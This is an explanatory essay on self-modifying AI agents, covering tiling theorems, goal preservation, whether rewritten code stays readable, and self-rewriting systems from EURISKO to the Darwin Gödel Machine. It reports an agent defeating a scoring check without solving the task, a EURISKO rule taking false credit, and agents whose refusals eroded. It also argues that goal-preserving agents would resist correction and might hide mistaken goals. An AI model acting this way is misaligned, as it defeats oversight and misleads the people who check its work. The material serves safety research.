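*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that a computer can run, though very inefficiently. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slower process searches for proofs. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 70 per cent corresponds to a price of 70 cents. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

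Suppose a short program generates an endless series of theorems, and the inductor keeps pricing them at 70 cents. A trader could buy each share, wait for the proof and make 30 cents every time. The inductor therefore has to learn to price these theorems close to $1, often long before their proofs arrive. Similarly, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor that uses it learns to expect that no contradiction will turn up within any time limit a program can calculate. It never becomes certain that there is no contradiction at all, because any statement the theory can't prove keeps a probability below 1 in the long run.

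The inductor also handles sentences like W. If each day has its own version of W, about that day's probabilities, the probabilities the inductor assigns to these versions converge on 30 per cent.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, includes two theorems about the inductor's later beliefs. According to the first, the probability the inductor gives a statement today is approximately the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. This alone doesn't imply that it trusts its later beliefs. An inductor that gives X 50 per cent might expect its later self to reject X if X is true and accept X if X is false. The average would still be 50 per cent, even though it would expect its later self to be wrong every time.

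The second theorem, called Self-Trust, excludes this. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

So if the inductor learns that it will later be more than 99 per cent sure of φ, it should already be about 99 per cent sure. This rule fails for statements such as "I will later give this statement less than 99 per cent". If the inductor learns that its later probability for this statement will be above 99 per cent, it can tell that the statement is false, so it should give it a probability near 0. The exact theorem therefore allows the inductor only a slightly blurred view of its later probabilities. For example, with a threshold of 90 per cent and a blur of one percentage point, a later probability of 91 per cent counts fully as above the threshold, and one of 90.5 per cent counts half as much.

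This is close to what A1 needs. Let φ be the statement "the pair my later self chooses is correct". If the later self writes a pair only when it is clearly more than 99 per cent sure of φ, A1 can expect to make about $9.80 or more without knowing which pair the later self will choose.

However, the theorem is about one inductor at two different times. If A0 is a new program with its own way of forming beliefs, the theorem doesn't apply. An inductor could still come to trust another program by checking many of its claims, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. But a newly written successor has no record of checked claims, and Yudkowsky objected to testing because a good record may not hold in new conditions.

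The theorem also holds only in the long run, and nobody has a useful estimate of how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if all its probabilities were set to 0 on the 23rd day. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about an irreversible change that an agent makes to itself on that day. An inductor also only forms beliefs, so it needs a rule for making decisions before anyone can ask whether it would rewrite itself.

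### An early tiling proof

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 post, adds such a rule and gives conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same. One condition is that the agent can predict the next move of any program it might turn into. In the post's example, an environment rewards the agent for doing a dance it only half remembers. If another program knows the dance and the agent can't predict its steps, the agent has a good reason to turn into that program. If the agent can predict the steps, it can copy them one at a time and stay as it is.

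This condition excludes most of the successors that matter, because the Vingean principle is about successors whose moves the agent can't work out. The post's author was dissatisfied for other reasons, namely that the proof uses exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit, and that it fails if the agent ever explores by trying actions it doesn't think best. Yet an agent that never explores may have absurd beliefs about the actions it avoids, as did the agent that wrongly preferred $5.

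### Agents that decide as if in advance

Demski and colleagues wanted to prove theorems about trust. By their definition, an earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one. They studied updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows.

The standard example is a game with a perfect predictor, who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying just loses $10, and most decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows one of these theories and learns about the game before the toss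 therefore has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that will pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, which is a complete list of what to do in every possible situation. UDT 1.0 chooses the action for one situation at a time, without knowing what it will choose in the others, and this can lead to a worse result. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in, but it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. UDT 1.1 chooses green both times. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that it chooses green in the other round, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red.

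### Three theorems about trust

The first theorem states that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. It assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it produces the behaviour. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy in which the agent rewrites itself.
2. There is another policy that looks the same from outside but involves no rewriting. The agent pretends to make the change and then behaves as the changed agent would have behaved.
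3. By fairness, the two policies are equally good.
4. So no policy with a rewrite is better than every policy without one.

Löb's theorem never comes up, because the agent doesn't have to prove that its later conclusions are true. But the proof is easy partly because the agent has made all its decisions in advance. Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying. The agent has no later decisions left to trust, and no real agent could choose its response to every possible situation in one calculation.

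The fairness assumption also leaves out the most common reason for rewriting a program, which is to make it faster. Suppose a lift's program takes ten seconds to decide where to go, and a new version would make the same decisions in one second. Passengers would be better off with the new version, but this definition counts a world as unfair if it rewards an agent for thinking faster.

The second theorem is about UDT 1.0, which makes each decision only when it comes up. It adds an assumption called policy coordination, which says that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must judge each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. This excludes the button game, where pressing green twice is the better policy but the agent thinks green is the worse button. The policy of only pretending to rewrite is as good as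 the agent's own, so the agent must judge each of that policy's actions, none of which is a rewrite, to be at least as good as its own.

Demski and colleagues criticise this proof themselves. The agent trusts its later decisions because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that they are good, not because of anything it knows about how it makes them. The theorem therefore assumes much of the trust it was meant to explain.

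Their third theorem has the same conclusion as the second, but replaces its assumptions with five others.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each rewrite fixes the agent's action in exactly one other situation, and that action can't be another rewrite. |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then taking the same later action anyway. |
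| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best combination" as from the best combination it could name. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0's rule, though it may not know which action the rule will select. |

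Suppose the lift's program considers fixing now where the lift will wait this evening. Fairness implies that this is worth no more than the best combination of something the program could do now and a waiting place this evening. Faith in joint argmax implies that the program expects at least as much as that combination is worth if it acts well now and the lift waits in that combination's waiting place. Action coordination implies that its evening self will think that place best, and knowledge of its decision procedure implies that the program is already certain its evening self will choose it. So the program expects to gain nothing by fixing the choice now.

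This is an advance because the agent now trusts its later self based on how that self will decide, without needing to know the decision.

### How strong the assumptions are

Faith in joint argmax is the most doubtful of the five assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose a chess program sees a move now that would give it a 58 per cent chance of winning. It could choose later, with more time to think, but it knows that it sometimes blunders, so it expects only a 55 per cent chance from whatever move it then thinks best. It will prefer to fix the move now. The assumption rules out such self-doubt, which a sensible agent with limited computing power ought to have.

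The agent must also hold probabilities about its own probabilities. The reflection principle of 2013 could make these consistent, but nobody can compute the resulting system. Demski and colleagues prefer logical induction, which creates a different problem. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it hasn't yet had time to reason. The researchers want the agent to use what it has worked out since then, unless it has a good reason not to.

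They explain this with a version of the coin game in which the coin may be biased and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses it could have shown, the agent should ignore the ones it sees and pay. UDT already handles evidence like this. The same problem is still unsolved for conclusions that an agent reaches by thinking. Demski and Martín Soto earlier produced a version of UDT for such agents, but no tiling theorem.

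Without these assumptions, UDT may not tile. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that the general conjecture is probably false, because deciding now how a later self should act is a different decision from the one the later self will face.

### Allowing for errors about one's later choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the 2025 paper, lets the agent be wrong about its later choices. If the agent undervalues them by at most ε, no rewrite will look more than ε better than leaving itself alone. In the chess example, ε is 3 percentage points, which is also how much the program expects to gain by fixing its move. The agent may also be somewhat wrong about whether its choices fit together and whether it will follow its own rule. These errors add rather than multiply.

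The follow-up then proves that the average error tends to zero for a certain kind of learning agent, but an average can tend to zero even if serious errors never stop. An agent that makes a serious error on days 1, 10, 100 and so on makes only seven in the first million days, and its average error keeps falling. Even one is too many if it leads to a rewrite that nobody can undo. Fallenstein wanted a guarantee that covers every rewrite, and this result falls far short of that.

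The learning agent needs further assumptions, and the follow-up offers three options. The first requires that the agent's action in one situation carry no information about its action in the other, and that one action be best whatever the other turns out to be. The second replaces this with a condition that the agent can check for itself, but the agent may then settle for less than the best result. In the third, the agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, though ever more rarely. It can do this without carrying out any rewrites, by trying the versions that only look like rewrites from outside. But a lift that tries every combination of actions will sometimes start its motor with the doors open, so designers would first have to exclude dangerous actions by some other means.

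All three versions keep the rule that a rewrite changes the agent's action in only one situation. They also assume that the agent has a single set of beliefs before and after the rewrite. The follow-up lists a successor with its own beliefs as an open question, and A0 is such a successor if A1 writes it as a new program.

### What a tiling theorem would give designers

Demski and colleagues think that tiling theorems are far from yielding significant practical advice, but hope to apply them beyond self-modification. For example, an AI that trusted its operators in the same sense would not want to interfere when they decided to shut it down. This would help solve the shutdown button problem that Yudkowsky raised in 2013, since the AI would have no motive to remove the button.

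Even a realistic theorem of this kind would show only that the agent has no motive to change certain properties, and these may be the wrong ones, since a bad goal can also persist through rewrites. The theorems so far show only that a rewrite is never strictly better than making no change. The agent might still make a rewrite that is equally good, so designers would need to add a rule that it makes no change when there is a tie.

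In a fair world, a readable lift program ties with a table of 100,000 unlabelled entries if both make the lift behave the same way, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one people can read. Designers could give it a reason, for instance by switching off any version they can't understand. But the agent's results would then depend on how it is written as well as on what it does. That would make the world unfair in the theorems' sense, so the theorems would no longer apply.

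## Does an agent that keeps its goal stay readable to people?

A self-modifying agent often has good reason to keep its goal, and theorists can say fairly exactly when it does. But under their theorems, an unreadable program is as good as a readable one that behaves the same way.

### When an agent keeps its goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program, which sends back rewards between 0 and 1. Because of a bug in the program, the agent can type a certain command to replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

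- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It types the command, because every position will then score 1.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present program will go on choosing the moves. The command seems to make no difference, so the agent may type it or not, and it could damage itself in the same careless way.
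- A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed program would choose different moves. It predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, so it leaves the command alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it will also choose perfectly by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a replacement that would play badly after some reply from its opponent. Keeping the present program would be better after that reply and at least as good after any other. The agent gives every reply some probability, so the replacement has a lower expected value and the agent rejects it. Any version it accepts therefore chooses perfectly too, and the same argument applies to that version's rewrites.

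An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so their agent may also make any change that leaves it no worse off.

The theorem applies to bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers got the utility function wrong and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. If they built the agent to learn its goal from people, as Steinhardt suggested in 2013, and its utility function changes as it learns, the agent will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

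### Small mistakes in choosing

No real agent chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall short by a small amount, ε. Each agent can receive a reward of up to 1 at each step, and it discounts a reward by a factor of γ for each step of delay. The most it can expect from any step onwards is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

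Suppose ε is 0.01, so the agent loses at most 0.01 of that 10 by its first choice. Looking ahead from step 1, the agent counts a loss at step t at only γᵗ⁻¹ of its size, so it may accept a rewrite that will lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. This limit is about 0.1 at step 23, 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67, when the agent's behaviour could be as bad as possible. If the agent couldn't rewrite itself and fell short by at most 0.01 at every step, its loss would never grow beyond 0.01.

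A small error in choosing can eventually destroy the agent's goal, but other flaws don't grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, its expected loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, however often it rewrites itself. The loss is also bounded, with different limits, if the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong or it discounts the future too steeply.

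These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to do so badly. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. The loss matters only to people who care about step 67 more than the agent did at step 1. Designers probably would, since they may have added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

### Why a goal gives no reason to stay readable

Everitt et al. and Tětek et al. assume that an agent's utility doesn't depend on how the agent is written, much like the fairness condition in Demski et al. Designers therefore don't have to list the rewrites they would welcome, such as those that save computing time. But the assumption also rules out any goal that includes being readable, so the lift's readable program again scores the same as the table of 100,000 unlabelled entries. In a real building, the table might answer a little faster, and an agent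 with the goal of short waits would then prefer it.

Readability can still serve a goal indirectly. If engineers repair a readable program sooner, a lift that aims for short waits has a reason to stay readable, at least while it breaks down often and can't repair itself. As its program improves, the lift is likely to break down less often and get better at repairing itself, which would weaken that reason.

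An agent may also have a reason to be hard to read. Engineers who can read a mistaken goal can correct it, and a realistic agent wants to keep the goal it has. It would then have a motive to hide its goal when the goal is mistaken, which is when people most need to see it.

### The suggester and the verifier

Like Fallenstein and Soares's agent, the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling paper has an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier that checks the suggester's proofs. The suggester can be as opaque as a large neural network.

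In the register example, the suggester might propose 2 and 6, or 6 and 2. Both pairs have the right sum and product, so the verifier accepts either. Someone who has read every line of the verifier knows that the pair will be correct, but not which pair it will be or why. The order doesn't matter here, but the part that nobody can read determines everything the proof leaves open, which can include things that do matter. For example, the rule that a lift must never start its motor with the doors open allows countless ways of running the lift, including one that never stops at the sixth floor.

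The verifier checks successors in the same way. It requires a proof that the successor will achieve the goal, but the proof doesn't have to show that people can read the successor. Even if the agent can get past the Löbian obstacle and trust a successor's proofs, the successor's verifier might be as opaque as its suggester, so a single rewrite could remove the part of the agent that people can read.

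A proof can guarantee that something is true without helping people understand why. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. Specialists understand Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, but a reader who had only the Lean proof would know that the theorem is true and very little about why. This may not matter much for a theorem, but people may later find that they proved the wrong thing about an agent, and they will then need to know how the program works to change it.

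### Barnacles

In another construction from the tiling paper, a successor pursues the original goal, G, plus an extra requirement, B, that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call B a barnacle. The successor acts only when it has proved that its action achieves both G and B. Anything that achieves both achieves G, so a proof that the successor will achieve G works just as it would without B.

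Suppose B is "the larger number goes in the first register". The successor writes 6 and 2 and earns its $20. But it judges its own successors by G and B together, so it can't approve one that might put the smaller number first. Later versions can add their own barnacles, and none can approve a successor that might violate existing ones.

This happens because the agent accepts anything that achieves its goal. An agent that looks for the best option would reject a barnacle that worsens its results. For example, a lift that minimises the average wait would reject a rule against stopping at the sixth floor. But a barnacle that doesn't worsen results could get into Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent too, since that agent can break ties in any way.

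Programmers have known of something similar since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a doctored compiler in his Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for the machine. Thompson's compiler added a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code for both tricks. The back door would survive even if the source code of both programs was clean, so people could read every line without finding it.

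A barnacle can also be something people want. If B is "people can read the code", the proof still holds, and every later version must also satisfy B. An agent that tiles could therefore preserve its own readability, if someone can specify B exactly.

### Agents that have to understand themselves

Some researchers expect self-improving agents to stay readable because readability serves the agents' own purposes. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, spent years helping to build large AI systems by hand, including software for Honda's ASIMO robot. His paper *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009) reports that such systems had up to about 80 modules, most of them black boxes with fixed inputs and outputs. No module could change how it worked beyond what its programmer had foreseen. Thórisson concluded that general intelligence would need systems that write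 their own code.

Nivel and Thórisson explain in *Self-Programming* that before a system can sensibly change one of its programs, it has to work out what the program does, what it needs in order to run, and when it is worth running. Code in ordinary programming languages doesn't express this information in a form that another program can use. Nivel and Thórisson's prototype, Ikon Flux, builds its programs from 64-byte fragments whose effects are explicit. It has no large ready-made components such as a planner, and it can give the system information about past rewrites. Only functions that don't need to evolve, such as device drivers and sound processing, are hidden from the programs that do the rewriting.

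A later system, AERA, learned to conduct a television-style interview by watching people do it. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) states that a system must represent its architecture "in a semantically transparent manner" to analyse and rewrite itself. Thórisson applied this idea to safety in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014). He argued that a system that can't analyse how it achieves its goals can't look for ways to improve, and that because AERA runs on explicit logic, people can "open the hood and take a look inside". He thought this would make such systems more predictable than ordinary software, though he said much work remained.

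The idea is older than AERA. *Dalek* (2026) recounts that Russell Greiner and Douglas Lenat's RLL (1980) required a system to describe each of its components in the same form as its ordinary knowledge, so that changing the description changed the component. This would help people because the documentation could never go out of date.

### Readable to whom?

An agent that edits its own code has a reason to keep that code explicit to itself, but not necessarily to people.

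A program can have full access to its code without understanding it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a formal model in which a self-improving program only has to recover the exact text of its source code before it simulates and changes itself. A lift program made of 100,000 unlabelled entries could do this.

Thórisson's systems reason about what their code does, so they need more than a copy of its text. But Nivel and Thórisson say that "what is good for a human programmer" suits a self-programming system less well. They recommend short programs in the style of assembly language, which lists the processor's elementary steps and is slow for most people to read. Programmers depend on descriptive names and on large components, such as a planner, that they can think about as single units. An agent that can search 100,000 annotated fragments in a moment needs neither.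 Better tools might translate the fragments for people, but the agent's need to read its own code wouldn't guarantee that anyone could build them.

Software engineering practice also counts against the optimistic view. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) says that engineers avoid self-modifying code because they can't control it, predict what it will do or analyse it without running it.

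The agent may not even have to understand its own changes. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes "experience-based AI", which learns from experience which changes help. In a set of slides, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) recommends changes that are small, tentative and reversible, that add to the system instead of replacing parts of it, and that are rated over time. One benefit he lists is that the system needs no reasoning or proofs about its modifications. But an agent that can keep a change because it worked has less reason to know why it worked, which weakens the case that self-improvement keeps code intelligible.

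Schmidhuber invented the Gödel machine, but he and his co-authors doubt that proofs make such agents safe, because a machine might optimise itself perfectly for a utility function that was flawed from the start. They would rather teach the agent and test how well it understands its constraints as it grows. They also give it some drives that it cannot delete, though they concede that careful programming can't stop it from altering its own hardware. Steunebrink goes further, calling it "wrong and unsafe" to require that each self-modification keep the whole new system verifiably safe. He wants the agent's values to settle while people can still switch it off. People would then rely mainly on tests, and Yudkowsky's AI that aims to produce smiles would pass them while it was weak.

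Small, reversible changes help reviewers, who can understand one addition much more easily than a whole new program. But if an agent adds 50 fragments a day, it will have over 90,000 after five years. Even if someone understood each fragment when it was added, there may be nobody who can explain how they all work together.

### Writing readability down

If agents won't stay readable for their own reasons, designers have to require it. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in MIRI's 2013 post on transparency, wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit" so that people could keep control of them, but a gate needs a more exact requirement than that.

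It could set limits on the text, such as a maximum length, a permitted language, or a name and a comment for every part. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent checking these limits, because they concern the code and not its behaviour. But the lift's table could pass most such tests if it were written as 100,000 short rules, each with a name and an accurate comment. A strict limit on length would exclude the table, but also any good program that has to be long. An agent that wanted to hide something could also choose misleading names.

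Designers could instead test whether people understand a new version, by asking engineers to explain it or to find a planted fault. This comes closer to measuring understanding, but it takes days of skilled work per rewrite, so it would be manageable for ten rewrites but not for Fallenstein's billions. The test would also have to ask about the agent's goal and its general way of choosing, because by the Vingean principle engineers can't expect to predict every move of a successor cleverer than they are. And if the agent gains by passing, it may do better to give the engineers a simple story that satisfies them than a true one.

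Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests looking for readability in an agent's specification. Claude Code, an existing coding agent, turned his 926-word specification of a coding agent into a program. The new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the lasting record and that people should improve an agent by improving its specification, since they can regenerate the code at any time.

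Most people could read the 926-word specification in about four minutes, and errors in one version's code wouldn't automatically pass to the next. But two programs can both meet the specification and differ in everything it leaves out, which leaves plenty of room for unspecified behavior to build up. Thompson's compiler shows that regenerating a program from a clean text doesn't necessarily remove such behavior. The specification also describes only what the agent should do, not why the agent, whose decisions come from a trained network, does one thing rather than another.

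The easiest condition to state exactly is that part of the agent must not change. Designers could require every successor to contain the same few hundred lines of verifier and goal, and to put every action through them. A gate can check automatically that the text is the same, and people who have understood those lines once don't have to read them again. The rest of the agent could become completely opaque. But as with the goal burned into the lift's chip, the surrounding code could change the inputs to the fixed lines, so someone would still have to prove that the inputs mean what they used to. The agent also couldn't improve those lines itself, so people would have to find and fix any mistakes in them.

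## What programs that rewrite themselves have done

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules, from 1976 into the early 1980s. It ended up with a small core it could not change. Lenat wrote EURISKO by hand and it contained no neural network, so it is much closer to MIRI's designed agents than the self-rewriting programs of the 2020s are.

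### EURISKO

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that the program stored each concept as a unit with labelled slots. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* compares a unit to a box. The unit for an energy gun in a war game had slots for what kind of thing it was, how useful it had proved, and who had entered it and when. EURISKO's rules of thumb were also units, so a rule could alter other rules as well as weapon designs. Each unit had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its results.

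EURISKO had a rule that suggested generalising anything that had often succeeded. It applied this to a rule called H12 by replacing an "and" in H12's conditions with "or". The new version looked relevant more often but never turned out to be, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. It gave each only some chance of taking effect and tracked the results. Two survived, one in altered form.

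Lenat's first attempts at this failed. Each rule originally had just two slots, for its conditions and its actions, and many slots held over a page of Lisp code. Changes to them were nearly always useless. Lenat then split the rules into many smaller slots with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and valuable new rules began to appear. This supports Thórisson's argument that a program needs explicit code to rewrite itself sensibly, and the slot labels also helped people. Even with these labels, some code wasn't safe to change. Lenat had also stored the program's control code in units, hoping that EURISKO would improve it, but reported that this "always resulted in bugs".

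EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 units about the game, and EURISKO spent some 1,300 hours of computer time simulating battles and deriving design rules from the results. Most players entered about 20 large ships. EURISKO's 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

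Lenat read the results after about every 12 hours of running. He deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he "understood and liked", and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win. A rule therefore had a better chance of surviving if Lenat could understand it. EURISKO did less well in elementary mathematics, where it found some useful rules but no powerful ones specific to the field. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that Lenat's earlier program AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that this promise "was not borne out".

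One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat examined the rule and couldn't see what made it so valuable. He then monitored it closely and discovered that it was getting credit for discoveries it had not made. This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could access all its code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

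The rule had been readable all along, but Lenat had to understand how it interacted with the scoring to see what was wrong with it. He was also lucky that one of the first rules EURISKO deleted was a rule for deleting every rule the machine had written.

### Readable code around an unreadable model

In most self-rewriting programs since 2023, a language model rewrites the scaffold around it, usually Python code, while the model itself stays the same. These programs can show whether people keep understanding and checking readable code while a machine rewrites it, but not whether a fully designed agent would stay transparent, because they were never transparent as a whole.

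The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, was an early example. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a program that generates other programs to solve tasks and changes according to how good their solutions are. The 2025 paper's own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, tests each new version on programming problems instead of requiring the proof that Schmidhuber demanded before every rewrite.

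The system started with one agent, made up of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each of 80 rounds, the system used an existing agent's test logs to propose a new feature, and that agent added the feature to a copy of its own code. The system kept any new version that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than the agent that wrote it. In the main experiment, only 41 of the 80 new versions could still edit code.

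The system then chose which agent to rewrite next at random, with weights given by

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solved half its tasks and had four working offspring had a weight of 0.1. One that solved only 20 per cent but had no offspring had a weight of about 0.05, so the system still picked it half as often. This kept weak versions available in case a later change made them useful, and the final best agent did descend from two versions that scored worse than their parents.

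The tests came from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and 14 per cent of the Polyglot exercises. The table gives the best scores after rewriting for the full system and three simpler versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
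| Always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always rewrites the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench. When the first agent wrote all the changes, the score still rose by 19 points, so most of the gain did not require agents that had become better at rewriting. The improvements carried over unevenly to another model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the rewritten agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. An agent rewritten for Polyglot scored 36.8 per cent on that benchmark, only slightly above the first agent's 35.6 per cent.

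People could read the scaffold before and after the rewrite. One important change removed the command that overwrote a whole file and added one that replaced a single passage of text, and a programmer could follow the new code in a few minutes. But the programmer couldn't tell from the code whether the change would help, because that depends on how the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an extra testing tool could just as well confuse the model.

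Benchmark scores determined which versions the system built on. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes and kept a complete record of which version came from which. They found no sign of harmful behaviour. They warned that repeated rewriting could make the code too complicated for people to understand, but eighty rounds were too few to test this.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop the model from reporting results of tools it had never used. One agent got a perfect score by defeating the check without solving the problem, although the researchers had hidden the scoring code from it. They found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see the code, so hiding it helped but, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* would lead one to expect, was not enough. The change that defeated the check was a short piece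 of ordinary code, so people who looked at it could see what it did.

### The successors

Scores have risen since. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent improved from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. On a set of 60 tasks, Wang and colleagues' system scored 56.7 per cent, and Liu and colleagues' scored 78.3. These systems use different language models and partly different tasks, so the figures don't show how much of the progress came from rewriting.

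The newer systems mainly improve the search for better agents. Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants does, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several of its attempts at once, or from how an agent in another line tackled the same task. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent. All of these systems still rely on tests to judge the results, and better search produces more changes for people to read.

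*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own program while it runs. The file on disk may then no longer match the running code, so reviewers need a record of every replacement to know which code to read.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that proposed each new feature, and agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable too. Its agents added a lasting memory and a way of tracking their own performance. When the researchers moved agents that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics to grading mathematics solutions, nearly all the benefit came from the rewritten procedure.

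In the main experiments, the agents still couldn't edit the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing which agent to rewrite. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change the tests and that rule too. Lenat's experience is a strong reason to leave the tests alone. The researchers also say their results don't yet show that improvement can continue without limit or accelerate.

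### When notes change an agent's behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that updated their model's weights, written memory, tools or workflows. One coding agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, went through SWE-bench three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With its notes available, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

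The only change was to the agent's notes, which were about fixing software and which anyone could read. Nobody had attacked the agent or altered its weights. Arbital warned about this situation, where a ban on editing code does not cover a database of useful ways to reason. Reading the notes might not have alerted anyone, because their effect depended on how an opaque model would react to them. A safety test run before the agent took its notes would have been badly out of date.

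Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models written records of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds that nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote the records themselves, which may have made the pattern unusually easy to pick up, but they saw similar results in simulated conversations.

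Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe. In one experiment, the researchers tested the models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. A gate that compared each version only with the previous one could easily miss this decline, so it would make sense to compare new versions with the original as well.

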